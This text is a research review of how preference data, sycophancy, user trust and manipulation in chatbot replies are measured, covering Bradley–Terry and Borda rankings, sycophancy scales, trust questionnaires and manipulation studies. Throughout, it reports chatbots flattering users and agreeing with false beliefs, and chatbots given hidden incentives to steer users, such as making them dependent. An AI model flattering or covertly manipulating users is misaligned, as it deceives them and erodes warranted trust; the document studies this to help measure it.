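With more information on each person, researchers can look for groups. *Segmentation of Potato Consumers Based on Sensory and Attitudinal Aspects* sorted tasters by their liking scores into groups of 48%, 16% and 36%. The largest group liked only one variety, Masquerade, and gave its lowest scores to potatoes with purple or pink flesh, while the 36% group had Purple Majesty among its favourites. Sorting people by their scores always produces groups with different scores, so the exact percentages matter less than the split over purple potatoes, which an average would hide.

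### A cycle that no rater makes

Raters with different rankings can produce a majority cycle even if each rater is consistent. Suppose 40% of a panel rank three replies A, B, C from most to least manipulative, 35% rank them B, C, A, and 25% rank them C, A, B. Then 65% pick A over B, 75% pick B over C, and 60% pick C over A. With these three rankings, a majority cycle appears whenever each group makes up less than half the panel.

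One person whose attention shifts could produce the same percentages, but nobody on this panel ever contradicts themselves.

### Pooled comparisons as an election

AI developers usually pool choices from many people without recording who made them. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the choices but is missing from the data, such as who the rater is or which criterion they had in mind. They proved that a Bradley–Terry model fitted to such choices ranks items by their Borda count, a rule from voting theory:

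Borda count of A = average share of raters who pick A over each other item

The proof assumes unlimited data with every pair compared equally often. An invented panel of ten shows how the result can differ from the average rating. Six raters give the replies one set of scores for manipulativeness, four give them another, and everyone's comparisons follow their own scores:

| | Reply A | Reply B | Reply C |
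|---|---|---|---|
| Score from each of the six | 9 | 3 | 2 |
| Score from each of the four | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Average rating | 6.2 | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| Borda count | 60% | 70% | 20% |

Reply A has by far the highest average rating and beats each of the other replies by six votes to four. Yet the Bradley–Terry model ranks B as the most manipulative, because all ten raters pick B over C. The comparisons record that six raters put A above B but leave out the six-point gap in those raters' scores.

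Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the possible harm with an imaginary chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. A few users need the grant badly, but each of their choices counts the same as anyone else's, so the chatbot learns to leave the information out.

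Average ratings may also be wrong. A rater may give a 9 because of a strong impression or a habit of giving high numbers, and comparisons discard both. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that serving the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. They show that average ratings and comparisons put items in the same order when raters' departures from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every item. The orders can differ when some items divide raters more than others, as manipulative replies may well do if only some readers notice the tactic.

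Borda counts also reward strategic voting. If the six raters wanted A at the top, they could falsely pick C over B. B's count would fall from 70% to 40%, and A would win with its 60%. Paid raters have little reason to do this, but people who vote on a public chatbot ranking may want a particular chatbot to win.

### What one vote per person leaves out

In the example of the ten raters, everyone always picks the reply they score higher, so their choices don't show how strongly they feel. If people choose less consistently when they care less, their consistency could show this. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) therefore give each user a separate Bradley–Terry scale and ask how well pooled choices identify the reply with the highest average value.

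The following numbers reproduce their central construction. Suppose 20% of users value reply A at 1 and every other reply at 0, while 80% value A at 0 and every other reply at 0.1. Suppose also that a user's log-odds of picking one reply over another are five times the difference in value. The minority then picks A in 99% of comparisons and the majority in 38%, so A wins about half overall. Every other reply also wins about half of its comparisons, so the Bradley–Terry scores are nearly equal, although A is worth 0.20 on average and each other reply 0.08.

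With one choice per user, no method can find A in such data. In the worst case, the best possible method loses a factor of about half the multiplier, or 2.5 when the multiplier is 5. The Bradley–Terry ranking can lose a factor of nearly the full multiplier or more when the multiplier is large. Gölz and colleagues point out that this applies to Chatbot Arena, a public site that ranks chatbots by users' votes. These are worst cases and do not show that any real ranking is that far off.

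Repeated choices by the same user can recover information that is lost when each user chooses only once. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) proves that the number of repeats needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/gap, where the gap is the smallest difference between two chatbots' average values. Halving the gap therefore adds a fixed number of repeats instead of doubling the number.

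One of their methods also deals with users who pick the same chatbot every time, whose log-odds would be infinite. It estimates each user's log-odds as

(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/wins) − (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/losses)

Four wins and one loss give 2.08 − 1 = 1.08, and five wins and no losses give 2.28. The bias in these estimates shrinks exponentially with the number of repeats, so their average over many users comes close to the true average.

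Real voting data contain few repeated votes from the same user. According to Aiyer and Shao, Chatbot Arena had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users in January 2024, an average of fewer than three per user, and those were rarely about the same task. The theory also uses the same multiplier for every user, which treats consistency as strength of feeling. A user who always picks the shorter reply out of habit would seem to feel strongly about it.

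### Measuring the spread

As a remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues propose estimating a distribution of scores for each reply instead of a single score. They tested this on comparisons published by Anthropic, in which some raters had judged which reply was more helpful and others which was less harmful. In one version of the method, differences between replies explained 89% of the variance in scores for helpfulness and 77% for harmlessness. When they mixed the two sets without labelling which criterion each rater had used, the figure fell to 53%, a sign that the data lacked relevant information.

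The distributions also reduced errors on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into misbehaving. A standard model trained on the mixed data scored a harmful reply above a safe one for 25% of jailbreaks. Scoring each reply by the low end of its distribution cut this to 13% in the best version, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%.

A wide distribution does not prove that raters disagree, because the method also counts careless and inconsistent choices as hidden context. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that, without information about who made each choice, no estimator in a broad class that includes maximum likelihood can consistently recover how much preferences vary between people.

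Paired choices don't determine even the absolute size of the total spread. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) shows that multiplying every reply's mean and standard deviation by the same number leaves all predicted choices unchanged. It fixes the scale by also asking whether each reply exceeds a lower threshold and whether it exceeds a higher one. If 84% of answers put a reply above the lower threshold and 50% put it above the higher one, then under a normal distribution the reply's mean is at the higher threshold and its standard deviation is the distance between the two. These two yes-or-no questions are in effect a very coarse rating scale.

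### Weighting raters or grouping them

If the data do record who made each choice, the analyst can give each rater a reliability weight. Crowd-BT, a model from 2013, treats a rater as a mixture of a skilled judge and a coin:

P(rater picks A) = weight × P(A beats B) + (1 − weight) × ½

If the scores give A an 80% chance, a rater with a weight of 0.5 picks A 65% of the time. The software estimates the weights and the scores together, so nobody has to say in advance which raters are good.

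Weighting raters this way works well when some are careless, but it can also treat a minority view as an error. On the panel where six raters always pick A and four always pick B, the model fits best by giving the six a weight of 1 and the four a weight of 0. A then wins every comparison that counts, so the divided panel appears unanimous. Deleting "misfitting" judges from a comparative judgement exercise carries the same risk.

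Whether the risk matters depends on the purpose. *Improving Annotation Quality* (Beck, 2025) distinguishes tasks that aim to find a true label from subjective tasks, in which disagreement is part of what researchers want to model. Reliability weights suit judgments about whether a reply contains a false claim, but they are harder to justify when raters judge whether it feels manipulative.

Mixture models preserve the minority's view by fitting a separate scale to each group of raters. The analyst chooses the number of groups, and the software estimates each group's size and scale, along with the probability that each rater belongs to it. This requires several choices from each rater. Suppose two groups are equally large, and in certain pairs one group picks the more flattering reply 80% of the time and the other 20%. A rater who picks the flattering reply in one of these pairs is four times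 as likely to belong to the first group as to the second. After three such picks, the odds are 4³ = 64 to 1.

### Juries of AI judges

A panel of AI judges poses the same problem, because the models differ in quality and researchers may have no human labels to check them against. Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, propose a method for such a panel, which they call "LLM-as-a-jury". It uses each judge's probability that A is better, not just its pick, and estimates a noise level for each judge:

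log-odds that a judge prefers A = [score(A) − score(B)] / judge's noise level

They tested the method, BT-σ, with eight small open models that compared summaries of news articles and replies in conversations. The table gives the average rank correlation with human scores, over four qualities such as coherence and fluency for the summaries and four for the replies:

| Method | Summaries | Conversation replies |
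|---|---|---|
| Average of the judges' probabilities | .452 | .546 |
| Bradley–Terry on picks | .473 | .573 |
| Bradley–Terry on probabilities | .494 | .585 |
| Crowd-BT | .484 | not tested |
| BT-σ | .505 | .598 |

Weighting the judges improved the results slightly. On the summaries, the best single judge, Google's Gemma 2 9B, reached .504 on its own. A jury is still useful when nobody knows in advance which judge is best, and BT-σ did as well as Gemma without using any human scores.

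The estimated noise levels reflect consistency more than accuracy. For the summaries, the inverse of a judge's noise level correlated .90 with how rarely the judge produced cycles, but only .72 with how well it agreed with people. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that if most judges consistently share a bias, such as a taste for long replies, the method cannot distinguish them from a majority that is right. They argue that a consistent minority judge can still gain influence. But the model has only one set of scores, so a judge with a different ranking either pulls those scores towards its own ranking or is treated as noisy.

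### The same AI replies, rated and compared

In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) tested whether comparing AI replies reduces disagreement. Thirty-three people on a graduate computer science course judged pairs of replies to 720 prompts from Anthropic's data. They rated each reply's quality from 1 to 5 and, at another time, said which of the two was better and by how much, with "no preference" allowed. Two people judged each pair in both formats.

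| | Ratings | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on the scores given (weighted kappa) | .48 | .43 |
| Agreement on which reply is better (weighted kappa) | .38 | .40 |
| Exactly the same preference | 54% | 59% |

For the ratings, the lower two rows use the preference implied by the two scores. Neither format produced clearly better agreement, but only about a quarter of the cases with strong disagreement in one format also had it in the other. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that ambiguity depends more on the format than on the replies.

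Noise could explain much of this result. With only two people per pair, one careless answer can create a strong disagreement that would probably not recur even if the same people repeated the same format. The annotators were inconsistent. A person's ratings and comparisons implied exactly the same preference in only 60% of cases, hardly more often than two different people agreed.

Raters also seem to differ from each other in lasting ways. On the weighted measure, which counts a full reversal as worse than a switch to "no preference", raters' agreement with themselves across formats was .50, while their agreement with each other within a format was about .40. The change of format probably lowered their agreement with themselves, so the true gap between the two figures may be larger. To separate noise from the effect of the format, the same people would have to judge the same replies twice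 in each format.

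## Sycophancy in AI replies and the trust it induces

Dsouza and Kovatchev's annotators judged which of two AI replies was better. AI developers usually ask for the same judgment when they collect comparisons for training, and it measures how much a reply appeals to people. People may like a reply because it is sycophantic, so a researcher who wants to measure sycophancy has to ask which reply is more sycophantic.

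### What people reward when they pick the better reply

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, examined 15,000 comparisons that Anthropic had collected to make its chatbots more helpful. GPT-4 labelled how the two replies in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and whether a reply matched the user's views. Sharma and colleagues then predicted people's choices from the labels:

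log-odds of choosing reply A = effect 1 × difference 1 + … + effect 23 × difference 23

Each difference is 1 if reply A has more of the feature, −1 if reply B has more and 0 if they are equal. This is a Bradley–Terry model in which a reply's score is calculated from its features. It correctly predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model.

Whether a reply matched the user's views was consistently among the best predictors of whether it was chosen. Truthful replies were also more likely to win. No single feature changed a reply's chances by more than about 6 percentage points, so agreeing with the user could raise the chance of winning an even match from 50% to about 56% at most. A ranking by appeal is therefore weak evidence of which replies are sycophantic, since a reply can win for many other reasons.

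All five chatbots that Sharma and colleagues tested in 2023 were sycophantic, and choices like these are probably part of the cause. They can't be the whole cause, because one of Anthropic's models was already sycophantic before it was trained with the reward model.

In a second experiment, raters saw a user's misconception with two replies, one that corrected it with an explanation and one that agreed with it persuasively. Most raters preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was hard to recognise. The raters were not the users who held the misconception, and they could not look anything up. The experiment therefore tested whether an outsider could tell a good explanation from a convincing falsehood, rather than whether people like hearing that they are right.

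### The Social Sycophancy Scale

Raters comparing replies for sycophancy need to know what the word covers. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) investigated which behaviours people see as belonging together. They wrote 30 statements based on dictionary definitions and earlier research, then reduced them to eight over three studies with 877 people. Each person read one conversation between a user and a chatbot and rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed with each statement about the chatbot.

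| Facet | What the statements describe |
|---|---|
| Uncritical agreement | Supporting the user's viewpoint; disagreeing with the user (reversed); questioning the user's assumptions (reversed) |
| Obsequiousness | Flattering excessively; seeming eager to please; trying to get into the user's good graces |
| Excitement | Showing enthusiasm for the conversation; seeming excited to engage with the user |

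The overall score is the average of the eight ratings, so excitement makes up a quarter of it and the other two facets make up three eighths each.

In the second and third studies, some conversations came from a chatbot with instructions to agree and flatter, and others from one with instructions to challenge the user. Readers rated the first kind as far more sycophantic, by 1.4 points in one study and 1.0 in the other. The facets correlated as follows:

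| | Second study | Third study |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement and obsequiousness | .61 | .49 |
| Agreement and excitement | .26 | .37 |
| Obsequiousness and excitement | .32 | .32 |

Cronbach's alpha for the eight statements was .86 and .83. Here it measures how consistently one reader answers related statements, not whether two readers would give the same conversation the same score. Hierarchical omega, which estimates how much of the variance in total scores comes from a single factor common to all the statements, was .70 and .61. The facets therefore have something in common, but a one-factor model fitted significantly worse than a three-factor model.

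The facets may have less in common than these figures suggest. The sycophantic chatbot was instructed to agree and to flatter, so the two rose together. The published means and standard deviations imply that among readers who saw the same type of chatbot, agreement and obsequiousness correlated only about .22 in the second study and .27 in the third.

The scale also leaves out sincerity and whether the user was right, both of which many people would include in sycophancy. Two of the five dictionaries that Rehani and colleagues consulted define sycophancy as insincere praise, but the team dropped the statements about sincerity because they caused statistical problems. A chatbot that supports a sensible plan scores as high on agreement as one that supports a foolish plan equally firmly.

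Rehani and colleagues then had three AI judges apply the scale to 838 conversations, including those that people had read. They concluded that the judges could do what human raters do. The judges certainly separated the two types of chatbot, but their ratings of the individual facets tell a different story. The table shows how many points higher each group rated the sycophantic chatbot:

| | People, second study | People, third study | GPT-4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
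|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncritical agreement | 1.76 | 1.19 | 2.55 | 2.45 | 2.24 |
| Obsequiousness | 1.65 | 1.27 | 2.09 | 2.45 | 1.97 |
| Excitement | 0.42 | 0.40 | 2.16 | 2.21 | 1.85 |

People rated the sycophantic chatbot as only slightly more excited than the other, while the difference in the AI judges' ratings was about five times as large. The judges' ratings on all eight statements seem to reflect a single general impression. People rated only a small part of the 838 conversations, but that is unlikely to explain the gap. Researchers could use these judges to find sycophantic chatbots, but the judges may be unreliable for identifying which kind of sycophancy a chatbot shows.

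### One question or three

The facets also differ in how they relate to trust and empathy. Each cell gives the correlations from the second and third studies:

| | Perceived empathy | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Uncritical agreement | .34, .34 | −.01, .02 |
| Obsequiousness | .09, −.06 | −.26, −.34 |
| Excitement | .45, .45 | .24, .25 |
| Whole scale | .32, .24 | −.08, −.11 |

The scale as a whole is almost unrelated to trust because obsequiousness goes with less trust and excitement with more. The same people gave all the ratings, so a general liking for the chatbot may account for some of the positive correlations, but it can't explain why these two correlations have opposite signs.

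A single question, "which reply is more sycophantic?", would hide these differences. Suppose reply A calmly accepts a user's bad plan, while reply B points out the flaw but surrounds it with compliments:

| | Uncritical agreement | Obsequiousness | Excitement | Scale score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply A | 4.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Reply B | 2.0 | 4.5 | 3.0 | 3.2 |

Raters who associate sycophancy with agreement will pick A, and those who associate it with flattery will pick B. The gap between the two Bradley–Terry scores will depend on how many raters hold each view. The scale's overall score also hides this difference, but researchers can still check the separate ratings.

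With real chatbots, too, how much more sycophantic one version is than another depends on which behaviour the researcher measures. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini with instructions to be either mildly or strongly sycophantic. An AI judge found that both versions validated the user in 94.3% of replies. But the strong version accepted the user's framing in 72% of replies, compared with 59% for the mild one. When shown the same conflict from each side, the strong version cleared both parties of blame in 63% of cases, compared with 41% for the mild one.

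Researchers could ask about each facet separately, as with pressure, falsehood and flattery in manipulative replies. Raters would say which reply goes along with the user more readily, which tries harder to please, and which sounds more excited. Since raters spend most of their time reading, three questions about one pair should take much less time than three pairs. But raters might give the same answer to all three questions, as the AI judges did. Giving each question to a different group of raters would prevent this, though every group would have to read the replies.

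Combining the three scores requires deciding how much each facet counts, whereas raters who answer the single question make that decision privately. Each set of answers also produces a scale with its own unit, so one unit of flattery may not equal one unit of agreement.

Comparisons have an advantage over the scale when both replies answer the same message. The user's plan is then the same in both cases, so a difference in agreement must come from the replies. The comparison still doesn't show how much agreement the plan deserved. Rehani and colleagues tested only ratings, so finding out whether three comparisons are more reliable than eight ratings would take an experiment.

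### What trust questionnaires measure

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether to confront a colleague. The chatbot's perceived trustworthiness is how honest and capable it seems, which both the user and an onlooker can judge. Induced trust is how the conversation changes the user's own trust in the chatbot. Reliance is behaviour, such as following the advice. Whether the trust is deserved depends on how good the advice is, which cannot be determined from the user's feelings.

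Most researchers measure trust with questionnaires. The best known is a 12-statement scale for trust in automated systems, which Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. According to *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018), they grouped words related to trust by statistical clustering and arrived at six factors, including reliability, integrity and familiarity. Seven of the statements express trust, such as "I can trust the system", and five express distrust.

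Researchers often reverse the five distrust ratings and average all twelve. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), a survey of the field, warns that this mixes two separate factors. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, tested the scale on 1,485 people who watched trustworthy and untrustworthy AI systems operate. A model that treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of one dimension fit the data poorly, while a two-factor model fit acceptably.

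This matters for people with mixed feelings. On a scale from 1 to 7, someone who is impressed by a chatbot but suspicious of it might give every statement a 6. Reversing turns the five distrust ratings into 2s, so the average is (7 × 6 + 5 × 2) / 12 = 4.3. Someone with no opinion who answers 4 throughout gets nearly the same score, 4.0. Asking which of two chatbots people trust more would also combine both feelings in one answer. A second question, about which chatbot they are more wary of, could measure the suspicion separately.

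Studies of sycophancy use various trust questionnaires. Rehani and colleagues took three statements from the Jian scale, while other teams asked whether the AI was honest, capable or well-meaning. Many of these questions measure something closer to perceived trustworthiness than to trust as Scharowski and colleagues define it, which requires the person to face some risk.

### Does sycophancy raise trust?

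*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2025) found that sycophantic replies increased people's trust in the AI. In one experiment, 804 people imagined being in a dispute in which most readers of an online forum had judged them to be in the wrong, then read an AI reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum. In another, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat their behaviour as either reasonable and justified or unreasonable and unjustified.

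| Increase with the sycophantic AI | Imagined dispute | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in its performance | 6% | 8% |
| Trust in its morals | 6% | 9% |
| Rated quality of its replies | 9% | 9% |
| Likelihood of using it again | 13% | 13% |

People who talked to the sycophantic AI were also more convinced that they had been right and less willing to apologise or make amends. In the imagined disputes, they trusted the reply that contradicted the forum's judgment more, so the extra trust was probably undeserved.

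In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, Yu and Rau (2026) wrote AI replies to personal and workplace conflicts at five levels, which they called critical, neutral, affirmative, sycophantic and hyper-sycophantic. The 1,003 participants rated how sycophantic each reply was on a new six-statement scale, and how much they trusted the AI. Perceived sycophancy rose with each level, with an especially large increase between affirmative and sycophantic. Trust rose from the critical replies to the neutral or affirmative ones, then fell as the replies became sycophantic.

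Yu and Rau's six statements formed a single dimension, which seems to contradict Rehani and colleagues' three facets. The study design may explain this, because the replies became warmer, more flattering and more one-sided together from one level to the next, so participants had little opportunity to distinguish these qualities. Four AI judges also put the levels in the intended order, but they used the rating scale differently from people, so a cut-off for "too sycophantic" based on human ratings might not suit an AI judge.

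The two results on trust can both be right, because Cheng and colleagues compared only two points. Suppose trust in Yu and Rau's five levels averaged 3.8, 4.6, 4.8, 4.3 and 3.7. Sycophantic replies (4.3) would then raise trust by 0.5 compared with critical replies (3.8), but lower it by 0.3 compared with neutral ones (4.6). Cheng and colleagues' non-sycophantic AI took a stand against the user, so it was more like the critical level than the neutral one. Their experiment can't show how much of the difference came from trust gained by agreeing and how much from trust lost by opposing.

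Naveed and Fain's results suggest that opposition matters more. They had 200 people discuss policy questions, such as whether to ban single-use plastics, with one of four versions of the same model. Trust averaged 3.73 out of 5 for the version instructed to put accuracy before agreement, and 4.26 for the version without special instructions. Making the model more sycophantic than its default did not significantly change trust, but with about 50 people per version, the study could have missed a small change.

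Participants trusted the default version more than the accurate version, although the default deserved less trust, at least on factual questions. When a simulated user kept insisting on a wrong answer, the default version still gave the right answer at the end in 59.6% of cases, compared with 81.9% for the accurate version. Participants never saw this test, so they could not have based their trust on it.

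How the AI agrees also seems to matter. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun and Wang, 2025), 224 people discussed self-driving cars with a chatbot that either moved towards their opinion or kept a balanced view, in either a neutral or a complimentary tone. Moving towards the user's opinion raised trust when the tone was neutral, but lowered it when the chatbot also paid compliments, a combination people found less authentic. This fits Rehani and colleagues' finding that obsequiousness goes with distrust while agreement does not. It could also explain part of the conflict between the two larger studies, since Yu and Rau's top levels included heavy praise, while Cheng and colleagues' instructions were about taking the user's side.

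An AI may be more likely to lose users' trust by agreeing with them about facts than about interpersonal conflicts, because users can catch factual mistakes. In *Flattering to Deceive* (2024), a study of 100 people, participants whose chatbot confirmed false beliefs chose to rely on it only 58% of the time and trusted it less by the end of the task, while trust rose in the comparison group. Advice about a conflict can't be checked against a known answer, so a user who gets bad advice may not find out until much later, if at all.

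### How seeing two replies changes trust

A user who sees only a flattering reply has little to compare it with. Cheng and colleagues' participants described the sycophantic AI as objective or fair about as often as the non-sycophantic one. Each participant had seen only one AI's response and could not see from it how a less agreeable AI would have answered.

A second reply provides that information. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), some ChatGPT users reported noticing its flattery by giving the same prompt to Claude or Gemini, which criticised what ChatGPT had praised. Users who write about this are probably more suspicious than most, but every rater in a paired comparison likewise compares two replies to the same prompt.

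People may trust a chatbot less once they notice its tactics. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) tested an interface that pointed out an AI's manipulative tactics during the conversation. People who used it rated the AI as less reliable and less ethical. These warnings were much more explicit than the cue readers get from seeing a second reply beside the first, so a paired comparison would probably reduce trust less.

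Thurstone expected this kind of contrast effect to be slight for handwriting, but for trust it could reverse the result. Suppose people who each see only one reply rate their trust in the flattering one at 5.2 on average and the balanced one at 5.0, but 65% of people who see both say they trust the balanced one more. In most conversations with a chatbot, as with the ratings, people don't see an alternative reply, so comparisons would underestimate how much flattery increases trust in ordinary use.

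The contrast could also favor the warmer reply, because a balanced reply may look cold beside it. A researcher therefore can't correct for the contrast by subtracting a fixed amount.

People who rate several replies can still compare them, even if they rate each one separately. Yu and Rau's participants read a series of scenarios and, judging by the published statistics, each rated about ten replies. Someone who has just read a balanced reply may be quicker to notice flattery in the next one. This might have contributed to the fall in trust at the highest levels of sycophancy. Cheng and colleagues' participants each met only one AI, so a similar fall was less likely among them.

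Seeing a franker answer for contrast helps a rater judge sycophancy, which is a property of the reply. But induced trust is an effect on the user, so anything the measurement reveals to the user can change it.

### Assigning people an assistant or letting them choose

The safest way to avoid the contrast is to randomly assign each person to one assistant and have them rate their trust after talking to it, as in Cheng and colleagues' experiments. Random assignment makes the groups similar at the start, so a difference in ratings at the end shows how much more trust one assistant induced than the other. However, the groups must be large for differences in people's general attitudes to AI and in how they use rating scales to average out.

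Asking about trust before the conversation as well as after it shows how much each person changed. On its own, this design can credit an assistant with a change that any conversation would have produced. Naveed and Fain asked people before and after each discussion how confident they were in their opinions. Confidence rose by 0.38 points on a five-point scale, which looks like an effect of the AI's flattery until one sees that the average change did not differ significantly between the four versions. The solution is to combine the two designs:

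extra trust from flattery = (after − before, flattering assistant) − (after − before, balanced assistant)

If trust rises from 4.0 to 4.6 with the flattering assistant and from 4.0 to 4.2 with the balanced one, flattery accounts for 0.4 points of the rise. Adjusting for the earlier ratings also makes this estimate more precise. If they correlate .6 with the later ones, the adjustment removes .6² = 36% of the variance in the later ones, and the study needs about a third fewer people.

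People have no opinion of an assistant they have never used. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues faced this problem in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), a three-week experiment with 1,364 people. At the start, they asked how inclined people were to take personal advice from an AI chatbot in general. Later they asked about the particular chatbot each person had used. They considered these different constructs and left the first answer out of their main analysis, though including it led to the same conclusion.

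That experiment compared a sycophantic AI with a neutral one, which avoids the problem of using a comparison AI that attacks the user. People still preferred friends and family to AI for personal advice, but that preference was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale with the sycophantic AI than with the neutral one. This measure is closer to reliance than most trust questionnaires, although it records what people said they were inclined to do.

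In another experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 500 people described a personal problem and had a separate short conversation about it with each of three unlabelled assistants, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging. They then picked the assistant they most wanted to keep talking to. The sycophantic assistant got 54.6% of the choices, and the published test statistic implies that the other two got about 25% and 20%. If these shares are proportional to Bradley–Terry strengths, the sycophantic assistant would win about 69% of direct comparisons with the runner-up.

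So being able to compare the assistants did not put most people off the sycophantic one. But they were choosing which assistant to talk to, and that choice measures appeal, as Anthropic's preference data does. Those who chose the sycophantic assistant tended to say it understood them best. They were no more likely than the others to say their choice gave the most useful advice, and people who chose the challenging assistant more often said it gave objective advice. Some of those who chose the sycophantic assistant might have picked another if asked which one's advice they trusted most.

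In another of the team's experiments, 391 people each talked to only one assistant, and the results were much the same. The sycophantic AI got higher ratings than the neutral one for emotional support and for making people feel valued, but not significantly higher ratings for information. These people had no second assistant to compare, so the contrast between assistants can't be the only reason people in the choice experiment felt better understood by the sycophantic one.

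Researchers could measure the contrast directly by having everyone use both assistants in random order and rate their trust after each. Only the ratings of the assistant each person used first would be free of contrast. The difference in these ratings between people who started with the flattering assistant and those who started with the other would estimate the extra trust that flattery induces. If people trust the flattering assistant less when it comes second, the cause may be contrast or fatigue. Another group that used the flattering assistant after an unrelated task of the same length would help distinguish the two.

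## Manipulation in AI dialogue

Whether a reply is manipulative is a separate question from how it affects the user. A reply can put heavy pressure on the user without changing their mind, and one that does change their mind may contain nothing a reader would object to. Researchers who ask people to judge manipulativeness therefore have to say whether they mean the reply itself or its effect, and where they draw the line between manipulation and ordinary persuasion.

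### Where persuasion ends

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind study, treats manipulation as a harmful subset of persuasion. A rational persuader is open about their goal and offers facts and reasons that the listener can weigh. Manipulation deliberately bypasses the listener's ability to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information. The study argues that manipulation always causes "process harm", because it disregards the person's autonomy, but causes "outcome harm" only if it succeeds and the resulting change is bad for the person.

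*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem et al., 2026) distinguishes manipulation from persuasion mainly by secrecy. A persuader argues openly for a position, while a manipulator pursues a goal hidden from the user and exploits their vulnerabilities. A chatbot that secretly steers a lonely user towards seeing friends can therefore be manipulative, whether or not it acts wrongly. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan et al., 2026) defines manipulation as covert, strategic influence that bypasses or interferes with rational deliberation to serve the manipulator's goals.

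Other definitions are broader. *But what is your honest answer?* (Eshuijs, Chaudhury et al., 2025) counts any attempt to influence beliefs, desires or emotions for reasons beyond telling the truth, so an accurate reply can be manipulative, and sycophancy counts as manipulation. *SELF-PERCEPT* (Khanna, Seth et al., 2025) defines manipulation as deceptive influence for personal gain, but its list of eleven techniques includes "persuasion or seduction", which can mean using logical reasoning to lower someone's defences. Akbulut and colleagues would usually count logical reasoning as persuasion rather than manipulation.

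Suppose a charity's chatbot says that it wants a donation and then describes a starving child in painful detail. Shen and colleagues would probably call this persuasion because the chatbot states its goal openly. A rater using Akbulut and colleagues' definition would have to decide whether the description informs the user's judgment or overwhelms it. A rater using Khanna and colleagues' list could count the emotional appeal as manipulation. Paired comparison does not remove this disagreement, because raters with different definitions may rank this reply and a calm sales pitch with a hidden goal in opposite orders.

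### Judging one dialogue at a time

Khanna and colleagues had five students read each of 220 conversations from *Survivor*, an American reality show in which contestants scheme against each other. The students said whether each conversation contained manipulation and, if so, chose the techniques from the list. Their agreement was .43 on Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among several raters and corrects for chance.

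That figure measures agreement across twelve labels (the eleven techniques and "non-manipulative"), not agreement on whether a conversation was manipulative. On average, about three of the five students chose the final label when it was "non-manipulative", but fewer than two did when it was accusation or feigned innocence. The conversations were also between people, who may manipulate each other in ways that chatbots do not.

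Shen and colleagues studied real conversations with AI. They had 1,035 people ask GPT-4o for everyday advice. In most conditions the chatbot had a hidden incentive, either harmful, such as making the user dependent on it, or beneficial. Two trained annotators then rated 17 of the conversations from 1 to 5:

| | Exactly the same rating | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | 35% | .61 |
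| Pursuit of the hidden incentive | 76% | .80 |
| Personalisation | 35% | .46 |

Alpha for manipulation can be .61 even though only six of the 17 ratings match exactly, because on an ordered scale alpha gives small disagreements less weight than large ones. The sample also included conversations with no hidden incentive, and raters agree more easily when manipulativeness varies widely. With only 17 conversations, all three alphas are rough estimates.

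Shen and colleagues also tested whether manipulation scores predict how much people's beliefs change. They had GPT-4o, rather than the annotators, score all 1,035 conversations using prompts from four earlier projects on manipulation and persuasion. Eight of the nine scores were almost uncorrelated with the size of the belief change, with correlations between −.05 and .04. The ninth, a general rating of persuasiveness, had a correlation of .14, which corresponds to about 2% of the variance.

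This test used the size of the change regardless of direction, so a participant who moved away from the chatbot's advice counted as much as one who moved equally far towards it. The direction did depend on the chatbot's incentive, and the odds that a participant moved towards the harmful belief were about twice as high when the incentive was harmful.

Akbulut and colleagues' larger study supports this. Across nine experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, how often the AI used manipulative cues did not consistently predict whether it changed beliefs or behaviour. A manipulativeness score, whether from ratings or comparisons, should therefore be read as a description of the text. Measuring the text's effect on users requires an experiment with them, as does measuring induced trust.

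### Fifteen scores and very different raters

Yue and colleagues had each of 13 chatbots talk to a simulated user in 1,000 scenarios. Judges scored each dialogue from 0 to 10 on fifteen strategies, such as fabrication, false urgency and emotional blackmail, for a total of 0 to 150. GPT-4o judged all 13,000 dialogues. Fourteen people also judged 1,680 of them, with two people scoring each dialogue.

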